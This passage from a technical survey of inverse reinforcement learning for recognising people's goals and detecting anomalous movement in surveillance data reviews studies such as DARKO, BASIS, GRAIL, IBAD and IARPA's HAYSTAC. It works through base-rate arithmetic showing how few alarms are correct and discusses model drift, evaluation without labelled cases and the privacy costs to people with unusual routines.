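Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this on 12 tracks through a small grid with puddles. Five tracks came from someone who avoided the puddles and seven from someone who ignored them. The analyst has to choose the number of groups, and the researchers chose five. The software learned two distinct policies and three copies, so the extra groups did no harm. Too few groups would be worse, because cyclists would have to share a reward with shoppers. The method also assumes that any later track has one of the goals already found, so it would still give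 the first cyclist the wrong goal.

### When does a new group open?

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed the fixed number of groups by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of them. An existing group attracts the next track in proportion to its size, and a new group does so in proportion to a constant $\alpha$:

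$$P(\text{group } k) = \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new group}) = \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of earlier tracks and $n_k$ is the number in group $k$. With 99 earlier tracks and $\alpha=1$, a new group has a prior weight of 1/100. Suppose the next five visitors walk to the bicycle rack and the software puts them in one new group. For the following track, that group has a prior weight of 5/105, and another new group has 1/105.

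The software multiplies each weight by the probability that the group's policy gives to the track's moves. Suppose the 99 tracks are divided equally among the shop, the office and the bus stop. If the new group starts by predicting random wandering, the first cyclist's five moves give it a probability of 98.9%, the same as the "other" explanation had with a starting probability of 1%. But the software then fits a reward to the new group. Once that reward gives each move towards the rack a probability of 0.5, a sixth cyclist joins the group with a probability of 99.4%.

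The model is less likely to open a new group as the archive grows. If $\alpha$ stays at 1, the probability of a new group after the first cyclist's five moves is 48% with 9,999 earlier tracks and 8% with 99,999. A car park with 1,000 visitors a day would collect that many tracks in about ten days and a hundred days. Waiting for ten moves raises the probability to 99.7% with the larger archive. The analyst could also increase $\alpha$ as the archive grows, or group only recent tracks.

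The result also depends on the reward that the new group starts with. During training, Choi and Kim's software draws this reward at random. For a track that arrives later, they use a shortcut, choosing the reward that best fits the track while also taking into account a general prior on rewards. Suppose a shopper strolls towards the shop in five moves, each with a probability of 0.2 under that goal. After 99 earlier tracks, a new group whose reward predicts wandering has an 8% chance of being assigned the track. If the new group's reward is instead tailored to the stroll and gives each move a probability of 0.8, the chance is 97%.

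The shortcut is reasonable for its purpose of estimating the new person's reward, but it would be misleading as a test for new goals.

### Tests with an unknown number of goals

Choi and Kim tested their method on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. They measured how much true reward a driver would lose by following the learned reward function instead of the true one.

| Method | Average number of groups found | Average loss |
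|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for every trajectory | – | 0.52 |
| At most three groups | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| At most six groups | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process, two versions | 3.1 and 3.3 | 0.36 and 0.35 |

The method limited to three groups did worst, although three was the right number. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so in many runs it must have merged drivers with different goals.

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combines the Dirichlet process with neural-network rewards. All groups share a network that turns a state's description into learned features, and each group has its own weights for those features. The experiments used three simulated grid worlds. In the hardest, the reward for a square depends on how many squares in the 3 × 3 block around it have a particular colour, which a weighted sum of the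 original features can't express.

Their method had lower losses than the two earlier ones, particularly with these complicated rewards. In tests with one to six goals and 16 demonstrations of each, versions fixed at two or five groups did worse whenever the number of groups didn't match the number of goals. With three goals, the best value of $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 1. Losses rose at lower values, which produced fewer groups, and at higher values, which produced more.

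Bighashdel and colleagues also compared two ways of assigning tracks to groups. The first calculates the probability of every group, including a new one, and picks a group at random using those probabilities. The second proposes a group using only the prior weights, then accepts or rejects it according to the fit. With 99 other tracks and $\alpha=1$, the second would propose a new group for the cyclist only once in 100 passes on average. The second takes less time per pass, but the first needed fewer passes and was more efficient overall.

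In *Deep Multi-Intentional Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Multi-Function Radar Inverse Cognition*, Feng, Jiang and Tang (2024) turned to an application closer to surveillance, aiming to infer a radar's goal from its transmissions. Their simulated radar had three tasks: tracking a target, classifying it, and operating with a low probability of interception. Each task weighted signal quality, bandwidth and transmission power differently.

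Feng and colleagues mixed 1,000 unlabelled trajectories from each task. The best method with a single reward mispredicted 69% of the radar's actions, while the best with several rewards mispredicted 5%. Its groups matched the real tasks with a score of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. K-means, a standard clustering method that doesn't use rewards, scored 0.37. Feng and colleagues didn't use a Dirichlet process, but they recommend starting with more groups than necessary and merging those that behave alike.

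The 2021 and 2024 studies both separated goals well, but every goal was well represented in the data and had the same number of demonstrations. A new goal in a car park starts with one track among thousands, and neither study measured how many examples the software needs before it gives such a goal its own group.

### What a new group can represent

Opening a group doesn't add features to the reward, so with only the original four, the software might still infer that the cyclists like walking between parked cars.

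Choi and Kim's grid world has a feature for each 2 × 2 block of squares, so a group's reward could be high in one corner of the car park. The model could then forecast that later cyclists will go there. But the features wouldn't represent the bicycle rack in that corner, and the model could put people who come to steal bicycles in the same group as those who come to park them.

Both methods also assume that a person keeps one reward for the whole track. This suits the cyclist but not the thief, who mostly walks like somebody going to the bus stop. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reviews methods that divide a trajectory into segments with different rewards. It also presents its own method, in which the probability of each new goal depends on the current goal.

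Suppose each of the thief's three steps beside a car has a probability of 0.01 for someone going to the bus stop and 0.5 for someone looking into cars. The three steps together are then 125,000 times as likely under the second goal. If each change of goal has a probability of 2%, switching to that goal and back has a probability of 1 in 2,500. Under the model, a switch would therefore be about 50 times as likely as no switch, before allowing for how common each goal is. However, the model needs to have learned from other tracks a reward for looking into cars, or be able to form one from three steps.

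Surana and Tannenbaum (2015), in *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments*, developed a switching model for surveillance. Like the Dirichlet-process methods, it can become more complex as data accumulate. They applied it to a simulated urban environment. On real video of people in a cafeteria, they tested a simpler model of typical movement that did not include rewards. This simpler model picked out a person who waited unusually long near the tables, but the researchers found such models ineffective for forecasting.

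### Adding a goal after the first visit

*First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2017) describes DARKO, a system that starts with no goals and learns from a camera that one person wears. Whenever the wearer stops, DARKO adds that place to its list of goals. It treats the movement since the previous stop as a complete trajectory and uses it to update the reward with one step of maximum-entropy IRL.

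DARKO's state includes the wearer's position, the objects they are holding and the type of place where they last stopped. Picking up a cup can therefore make the kitchen a more likely destination. The analyst has to specify the types of object and place in advance, but the software finds the locations.

The researchers recorded about 200 activities in two homes, two offices and a laboratory. DARKO gave the wearer's true goal an average probability of 49% across the five environments, compared with 40% for logistic regression, the next best method, and 15% for guessing. Replacing the automatic detection of stops and objects with hand-made labels raised DARKO's figure to 76%, which means many of its errors came from the detection step.

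Rhinehart and Kitani acknowledge that DARKO makes wrong predictions on the first trip to a new goal, because the goal isn't on its list of goals until the wearer arrives. They reported the median error for forecasts of trip length because these first trips would have dominated the average.

In the car park, a similar system could add the rack as a goal when the first cyclist stops there, then recognise that the second cyclist is heading for it. It would also add any place where somebody stops to answer the phone. If a thief pauses beside six cars, the system would add six new goals, and the next thief to stop at one of them would seem to have reached a known destination.

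### Learning from related tasks

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) presents BASIS, a method that trains on a range of tasks in a simulator before it observes anyone. Its reward is the familiar weighted sum of features, but BASIS learns the features itself. All the tasks share these features, and each task has its own weights.

When the software receives demonstrations of a new goal, it starts with the average of the weights for the practice tasks and adjusts those weights to make the demonstrated actions more probable. It also updates its predictions of which features the demonstrator will encounter later, so that they stay consistent with the new behaviour.

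In one test, BASIS first trained on tasks that each involved collecting a single type of fruit. The demonstrator then showed an 80% preference for red fruit and a 20% preference for orange fruit, a combination absent from the training tasks. After 100 demonstrations, BASIS estimated the reward more accurately than the competing methods did after 1,000. On two simulated driving tasks with new combinations of speed, following distance and lane, BASIS needed only one demonstration to achieve a lower error than the other methods.

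Reproducing the behaviour was harder. In the fruit task, the demonstrator scored only 40 points, and the agent still fell 15 points short of that after 10,000 demonstrations. The competing methods did worse.

The new goals in these tests were combinations of familiar preferences. For example, if the features count red, orange and green fruit, weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 can describe the demonstrator's goal. BASIS keeps its features fixed while learning from demonstrations, so no weights on these three features can describe a preference for blue fruit.

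An analyst could prepare for the bicycle rack by training the model on trips to many different squares. To prepare for a thief, the analyst would have to simulate people who look into cars, so somebody must already have thought of that goal. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the need to design relevant practice tasks is a limitation. BASIS is also designed for demonstrations that all share the same new goal, so in a car park another method would first have to separate the cyclists from everyone else.

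### Learning a policy for each goal

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) starts with a list of goals and demonstrations of each. It learns a separate policy for every goal, using imitation or a form of IRL. It then compares each policy's predicted actions with the observed ones and selects the goal with the smallest average squared difference.

This lets the software learn people's habits. For example, someone might always go to the grocery store through a park to the north, even though a route that starts eastward is just as short. If that person sets off eastward, they are probably going somewhere else. In a grid-world version of this problem with two goals, GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20–40% of the track. A method that learned its policies by trial and error, without demonstrations, had an F1 of about 0.3–0.5.

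With six possible goals and 30% of the track visible, the version of GRAIL that uses behavioural cloning had an F1 of 0.84 for agents that made unnecessary turns, compared with 0.57 for the trial-and-error method. For agents that took the shortest path, the trial-and-error method did better, with 0.87 compared with 0.79 for GRAIL. The unnecessary turns also appeared in GRAIL's training demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how GRAIL would handle an unfamiliar habit.

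Adding a known goal takes little data or training time. In the grid world, the cloning version needed only seven demonstrations and about five seconds of training per goal. But somebody first has to identify the seven cyclists' tracks. Without a policy for the rack, GRAIL would choose whichever of the other destinations fits best. Elhadad and colleagues leave recognising goals outside the list to future work.

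The methods differ in what they need to know and in how new the tested goals were:

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Was it tested on a goal outside its list? |
|---|---|---|
| Bighashdel and colleagues' method | State features and a value for $\alpha$ | It found unlabelled goals, but all of them were in the training tracks |
| DARKO | Types of object and place, and a way to detect stops | Yes, but it could predict a goal only after the first visit |
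| BASIS | A simulator, related practice tasks and demonstrations of the new goal | Yes, on new combinations of familiar preferences |
| GRAIL | A list of goals and demonstrations of each | No |

### Goals proposed by language models

A vision-language model might suggest the right goal from a single visit, because the video shows a person pushing a bicycle towards a rack. An analyst could give the model a few frames and ask what the person might be trying to do. The software could then convert each suggestion into a destination or a reward, add it to the hypothesis space, and use Bayes' rule to compare it with the existing goals based on the person's track.

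GIFT uses a language model to describe the intention behind a demonstration. Its tests don't show how often a suggested goal would be right for a stranger on surveillance video.

Asking the language model for suggestions after the track is complete creates the same problem as Choi and Kim's shortcut, because it can tailor the goal to the track. Suppose the three known destinations each start with a probability of 33%, and the suggested goal starts with 1%. If the strolling shopper pauses near a lamp post, the language model might suggest the lamp post as the destination. With a probability of 0.5 for each of the five moves, that goal would end up at 75%, ahead of the shop.

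The language model could have suggested any of the 400 squares in the car park, so a fairer calculation divides the 1% among them all. The lamp post then gets only 0.7%. The rack still gets 88% for the first cyclist's five moves, because those moves fit the known destinations so badly.

The analyst could also ask the language model for suggestions in advance, using a picture of the empty car park. The model then can't tailor its suggestions to a particular track, and the bike rack can be on the list before the first cyclist arrives. But the picture gives little indication of goals such as meeting a friend or looking into cars.

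## What does an alarm say about the person observed?

Suppose the software raises one alarm about the cyclist and another about the thief. Depending on the detector, an alarm can mean that a track is rare, that no goal in the model explains it, that it differs from what this person usually does, or that it resembles known wrongdoing. A track can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others, so it is easy to read more into an alarm than the software has calculated.

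### Rare, unexplained, out of character or suspicious

| Label | What the analyst compares the track with | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Everybody's recorded tracks | A driver who uses a remote parking space |
| Unexplained | The goals or activities in the model | The first visitor to the bicycle rack |
| Unlike this person's past | The same person's earlier tracks | An employee's first night shift |
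| Suspicious | Known patterns of unwanted behaviour | A warden who looks into parked cars |

Dee and Hogg (2004), in *Is it interesting?*, separate rare behaviour from behaviour that would interest a security guard. Stepping off a path because something is blocking it is rare, but a guard wouldn't care. They also mention an earlier model of pedestrian movement whose major outlier turned out to be a cyclist. They argue that an analyst can conclude only that such a track doesn't fit the model.

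Dee and Hogg's own detector, described in *Detecting inexplicable behaviour*, looks for unexplained tracks instead of rare ones. It treats every exit from the scene as a possible goal. In each video frame, the software works out which exits lie ahead of a walker, which lie behind, and which the walker could reach by turning one or two corners. It adds a penalty to an exit when the walker moves away from it. The final score is the lowest total penalty of any exit, divided by the length of the track. Someone who crosses the car park by a route nobody has used before still gets a low score if they head steadily for an exit. Dee and Hogg set the penalties themselves instead of learning a reward, so this is goal recognition without IRL.

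One test of the software used 269 tracks from a real car park, six of them by actors. Seven volunteers watched a video of each track and rated, from 1 to 5, how interesting a security guard would find it. The rank correlation between the software's scores and the average rating was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 23 tracks in a foyer, mostly of actors who met, fought or slumped to the floor, the correlation was 0.64. The software's scores matched the ratings more closely for staged scenes than for ordinary people arriving for work.

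In some cases, the volunteers were responding to things that a track doesn't contain. An ambulance in the car park scored low because it drove normally towards an exit, but some volunteers found it interesting because it was an ambulance. The volunteers also disagreed about some low-scoring tracks of people who used remote parking spaces. In the foyer, two actors met and walked on, and some volunteers rated this highly because they thought a package had changed hands.

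In *Finding "Unexplained" Activities in Video* (2011), Albanese, Molinaro and colleagues start with a list of known activities, which can be normal or suspicious. They represent each activity as a diagram of possible actions with probabilities. For a deposit at a cash machine, the actions include inserting a card, inserting cash and taking the card back. The software divides the probability of an observed sequence by that of the most probable version of the activity. In one example this gives 0.875, so there is a 12.5% chance that the sequence is unexplained, if no other activity could account for the same actions.

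The researchers compared the software with human annotators on staged videos of people exchanging packages and leaving or collecting objects. At the best threshold, 60%, the software found entirely unexplained segments with a precision of 70% and a recall of 69%. A second version, which looks for segments with at least one unexplained action, had a precision of 67% and a recall of 72%. This version would suit the example of the thief, who behaves oddly for only three steps. But the annotators had studied the diagrams and marked whatever the diagrams didn't cover, so these figures measure agreement about what is unexplained, not how often the people in the videos were doing anything wrong.

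A detector that compares people with their own past can give two people different scores for the same track, for example when the night shift is new for one employee and routine for another. It also misses a thief who has stolen every Friday since the recordings began, because the thefts are part of that person's normal behaviour.

*Detection of Anomalous and Suspicious Behavior Patterns from Spatio-Temporal Agent Traces* (Kaluža, 2013) calls behaviour anomalous if it is far from every known normal pattern, and suspicious if it is close to at least one known unwanted pattern. Looking for anomalies can reveal threats that nobody foresaw, but it also flags any normal behaviour missing from the examples of normal behaviour. Looking for suspicious behaviour requires an expert to list the unwanted patterns, and finds only threats on that list.

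Kaluža also shows what an analyst would need to know to get from unusual to harmful. Let $n(b)$ be the probability of behaviour $b$ among ordinary people, $s(b)$ its probability among people with harmful intentions, and $\lambda$ the share of behaviour that is ordinary. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid b) = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,s(b)}{(1-\lambda)\,s(b) + \lambda\,n(b)}$$

A reward learned from ordinary recordings provides information about $n(b)$, the probability that an ordinary visitor shows behaviour $b$, but not about $s(b)$, the probability that a thief does. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary visitors walks to the parcel locker, and so does 1 in 1,000 thieves. The walk is rare, but seeing it doesn't change the probability that the visitor is a thief. Now suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary visitors looks into several cars, and half of all thieves do. This behaviour is 500 times as common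 among thieves, but if 1 in 10,000 visitors is a thief, only about 5% of the people who look into several cars are thieves.

When nobody has recordings of harmful behaviour, the analyst has to assume a value for $s(b)$, and that assumption can decide who gets flagged. In Kaluža's example, a person at home was standing in the kitchen in 3 of 100 observations, lying in the kitchen in 7, standing in the bedroom in 8 and lying in the bedroom in 82. If the analyst assumes that harmful behaviour is equally likely to take any of these forms, standing in the kitchen is the most suspicious because it is the rarest. If the analyst instead assumes that harmful behaviour combines postures and rooms independently, the same counts make lying in the kitchen the most suspicious, which is more sensible for someone who may have fallen.

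### How many alarms are correct?

The 2019 detector flags trips with a low learned reward. In the GeoLife test where 5% of the trips were anomalous, Oh and Iyengar report an average recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.178 for the version that also checks the model's confidence. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 trips are anomalous, the detector finds about 40 of them and raises about 228 alarms in total. About 187 of those alarms concern ordinary trips, so the detector flags 19.7% of all ordinary trips, close to the rate in the test with 10% anomalies.

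Now suppose that only 1 trip in 1,000 is a true case and that both error rates stay the same:

| Per 1,000 trips | 50 true cases | 1 true case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | about 40 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 187 | 197 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 17.8% | 0.4% |

About 1 alarm in 240 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about 1 ordinary trip in 1,200 instead of 1 in 5, while still catching as many true cases.

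By the same numbers, someone who makes two ordinary trips a day would set off almost three false alarms a week. If the false alarms were independent, only about 5% of such people would get through a week without one.

A much better detector would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Kaluža describes one that finds every harmful case and flags only 0.04% of ordinary behaviour. If 2% of cases are harmful, 98% of its alarms are correct, but if only 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, 20% of them are.

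An operator could wait for repeated alarms about the same person, although errors on different days usually aren't independent. If they were, requiring alarms on three separate days would raise the share of correct alarms from 0.4% to about 6.5%, given the error rates from GeoLife and 1 true case per 1,000 people. But a wheelchair user who takes the long ramp every morning can set off a false alarm every morning for the same reason. The repetition then adds no evidence and concentrates the false alarms on a few people.

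Most of the anomalies in the GeoLife calculation were other people's ordinary trips, so even a "correct" alarm usually points to something fairly innocent. The precision of 17.8% mainly measures how well the detector recognises behaviour unlike a particular person's past. Nobody knows what share of its alarms would concern a crime, and these data can't provide an estimate.

### When normal behaviour changes

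Error rates also change after installation. Suppose a detector flags any route that fewer than 1% of visitors took in the training data, including a short cut through a hedge that 0.5% took. A year later, the short cut has become a path that 15% of visitors use. If nobody has updated the detector, it now flags that 15% for taking a normal route.

Constant updating avoids this, but it can train the software to accept harmful behaviour. Suppose a detector compares how long someone spends beside parked cars with their previous visit, and raises an alarm if the time has grown by more than two minutes. A thief who stays one minute longer on each visit never sets off the alarm, even after 30 more visits, when he is staying half an hour longer than he did at first. A detector that always compared against the first visit would have raised an alarm on the third increase.

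A model of a whole group is harder to shift than a reward learned for one person. One thief among 1,000 visitors barely changes the average feature counts, but if ten of one person's latest twenty trips involve looking into cars, those trips carry half the weight in that person's average.

Leaving all flagged tracks out of the updates would also exclude the first customers at the parcel locker. The model would never learn that the locker is normal, and would go on flagging everyone who uses it. Somebody therefore has to decide which flagged tracks are harmless enough to learn from. Keeping a copy of the old model also helps. When the updated model stops flagging something that the old one still flags, the analyst can check whether a change at the site explains it.

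*Anomaly detection for evolving maritime trajectories with continual learning* (Julian, Koh and Bifet, 2026) addresses this kind of drift in ship movements, which change as traffic grows, political events disrupt routes and the climate warms. A network trained only on recent data can forget older patterns, such as the routes ships take around winter ice. Continual learning updates a model as new data arrive while preserving what it learned earlier. The paper's system, CLAISA, uses adapters, which are usually small trainable parts added to an existing network. It learns which movements to expect given a ship's position and recent course.

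On synthetic tracks from quiet waters and busy shipping lanes, CLAISA reduced forecasting errors and consistently detected anomalies better than the comparison methods. This supports continual learning as a way to keep up with changing traffic. But lower forecasting errors alone can't show that updating is safe, because a model that had learned to treat smuggling as normal would also forecast smugglers' movements more accurately.

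### Testing without known cases

An analyst can't calculate precision or recall without knowing which tracks are true cases. In 2019, Oh and Iyengar knew of no public GPS data set with labelled anomalies. The closest they could find was a set of normal, aggressive and drowsy drives by six drivers.

Actors are one substitute, but Dee and Hogg are sceptical of them. If the actors are colleagues of the researchers, they may know how the software works. If the researchers tell them what to do, the test only shows that the software detects the researchers' idea of odd behaviour. Dee and Hogg's example of a bad instruction is a request for suspicious behaviour "like walking from car to car" in a wavy line. The thief in the car-park example is a weak test case for the same reason.

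The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced a programme in *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) to model normal human movement in enough detail to detect subtle departures from it. The teams first build a large simulation of people's daily activities and journeys. Some teams then insert additional activities, and others try to find them. The organisers know exactly what was inserted, and the test is tougher than adding random detours to recorded tracks because the inserting teams have a reason to make their additions hard to find.

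IARPA's programme summary *HAYSTAC*, revised in June 2025, gives a 44-month schedule and two targets. The systems should identify 80% of anomalous activity and generate normal activity that is only 10% detectable. The summary doesn't describe the 10% as a false-alarm rate for real people. If a detector did flag 10% of ordinary people and 80% of true cases, and 1 person in 1,000 were a true case, about 1 alarm in 126 would be correct. The summary names artificial intelligence and microsimulation as methods, but it doesn't mention IRL or report any test results.

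IARPA presents privacy as part of the programme's purpose. According to the summary, a detailed model of normal movement "separates anomalous movement from that which maintains an expectation of privacy". This would make a person's privacy depend on the detector's errors. Shift workers, carers and wheelchair users may move in ways that a model classifies as unusual, which would give them a weaker claim to privacy than people with common routines. Learning what is normal also requires data about everyone's movements, at least if the simulation is to be realistic. Software that can generate undetectable normal activity could also help someone disguise harmful activity.

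Another approach is to alter recorded tracks. In *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026) did this with ships in the Baltic Sea. Their software maps the routes ships can feasibly take, then measures how far each voyage departs from them, how efficient it is, how much its motion varies and how close it comes to submarine cables. They generated anomalies by distorting voyages, in some cases taking into account the location of cables or other infrastructure, and trained a classifier to recognise them. Its AUC was 0.837, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

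Including the distance to cables brings the detector closer to recognising suspicious behaviour, because that distance reflects a particular idea of what a hostile ship might do. But the classifier learned from artificial anomalies, and the AUC measures how well it recognises anomalies made by the same general method. A saboteur who follows a normal shipping lane across a cable might look different from those anomalies.

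*A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (Gocer, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) tries to evaluate detectors without known cases. It scores a detector on whether it flags a consistent share of the data, whether the flagged movements are physically plausible as anomalies, how clearly the scores separate flagged from unflagged data, and whether it finds extreme cases. On one day of US ship reports, Isolation Forest scored 1.000, 0.672, 0.636 and 0.907 on these measures, an average of 80.37%.

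The index can help an analyst notice a faulty detector, for example one that flags 1% of ships in one batch and 30% in the next, but it doesn't measure how many of the flagged ships were doing anything wrong. A detector that flagged the same harmless ferries every day would be perfectly consistent, and its scores could separate them clearly from other ships.

An operator can also check the system in use by reviewing samples of tracks. Reviewing alarms gives an estimate of precision. Estimating recall takes far more work because the reviewer has to find missed cases among the unflagged tracks. With the GeoLife error rates and 1 true case in 1,000, only about 1 unflagged trip in 4,200 would be a missed case. Both estimates assume that the reviewer can recognise a true case, which often isn't possible from a track alone.

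### What can a reviewer check?

A reviewer needs to know why the software raised an alarm. *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) presents a detector that gives reasons in terms of daily routines. It describes each day as a mixture of six templates, such as a nine-to-five working day, a student's day and a day at home. The software finds these templates with a method developed for finding topics in documents, treating each combination of quarter-hour and activity as a word.

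A neural network then predicts someone's mixture for a particular date from that person's earlier days. If $\hat\theta_k$ is the predicted share of template $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the observed share, the anomaly score is

$$\sum_k \theta_k \log\frac{\theta_k}{\hat\theta_k}$$

Suppose there are only three templates, and the software predicts 70% work, 25% leisure and 5% staying at home. A day split 60%, 35% and 5% scores about 0.03, while a day split 5%, 5% and 90% scores about 2.4. The reviewer can see that the second score is high because the person apparently stayed at home on a working day, and can check whether it was a public holiday. A single low reward from a neural network doesn't show the reviewer what to check.

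The reason given for an alarm is only as reliable as the activity labels behind it. The software labels every quarter-hour of a day's timeline as "home" unless the data show another activity, so someone whose phone was off all afternoon can seem to have spent it at home. For the GeoLife data, a language model guessed the activities from nearby places, the time and length of each stay, and the person's earlier visits to the same place. Using earlier visits makes sense for routine behaviour, but it could lead the model to label a new activity at a familiar place as the usual one. A reviewer should be able to see the original positions and any gaps in them, as well as the template names.

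The templates also leave out where the activities took place, so the mixture stays the same if someone goes to a different workplace at the usual hours. Azarijoo and colleagues intend this, because they want to detect changes in routine even when every place is familiar, but a reviewer therefore can't learn of an unusual address from the explanation.

To test IBAD, the researchers replaced one day in each person's record with either someone else's day or one of the person's own days from a different part of the week. On GeoLife, the AUC was 0.71 for other people's days and 0.60 for the person's own. On a much larger simulated data set for Los Angeles, it was 0.89 and 0.79. Isolation Forest, which gives no such explanation, did about as well in the simulation, with 0.89 and 0.80. When IBAD's templates came from a US travel survey instead of the GeoLife data, which come mainly from Beijing,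 its AUCs on GeoLife fell to 0.63 and 0.47. Templates from one population may therefore be a poor basis for explaining the behaviour of another.

The test probably favours IBAD somewhat, since the researchers inserted a day only if its template mixture differed enough from that of the day it replaced. The test also counts a person's Sunday routine on a Tuesday as an anomaly, although the person may just have taken a day off. Azarijoo and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations help human reviewers make better decisions. A clear explanation could make a reviewer too ready to accept a false alarm.

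An IRL detector with a weighted-sum reward can explain an alarm differently, by showing how much each feature contributed to the score. Suppose a walker crosses ten squares of pavement at −1 each and passes through four gaps between parked cars at −3 each. The gaps account for 12 of the 22 points lost. A reviewer can check the video to see whether the walker really went between the cars, and whether a delivery van was blocking the pavement. But another reward that fits the recordings equally well might divide the 22 points differently. The breakdown shows how the software calculated its score, which may have little to do with why the person took that route.
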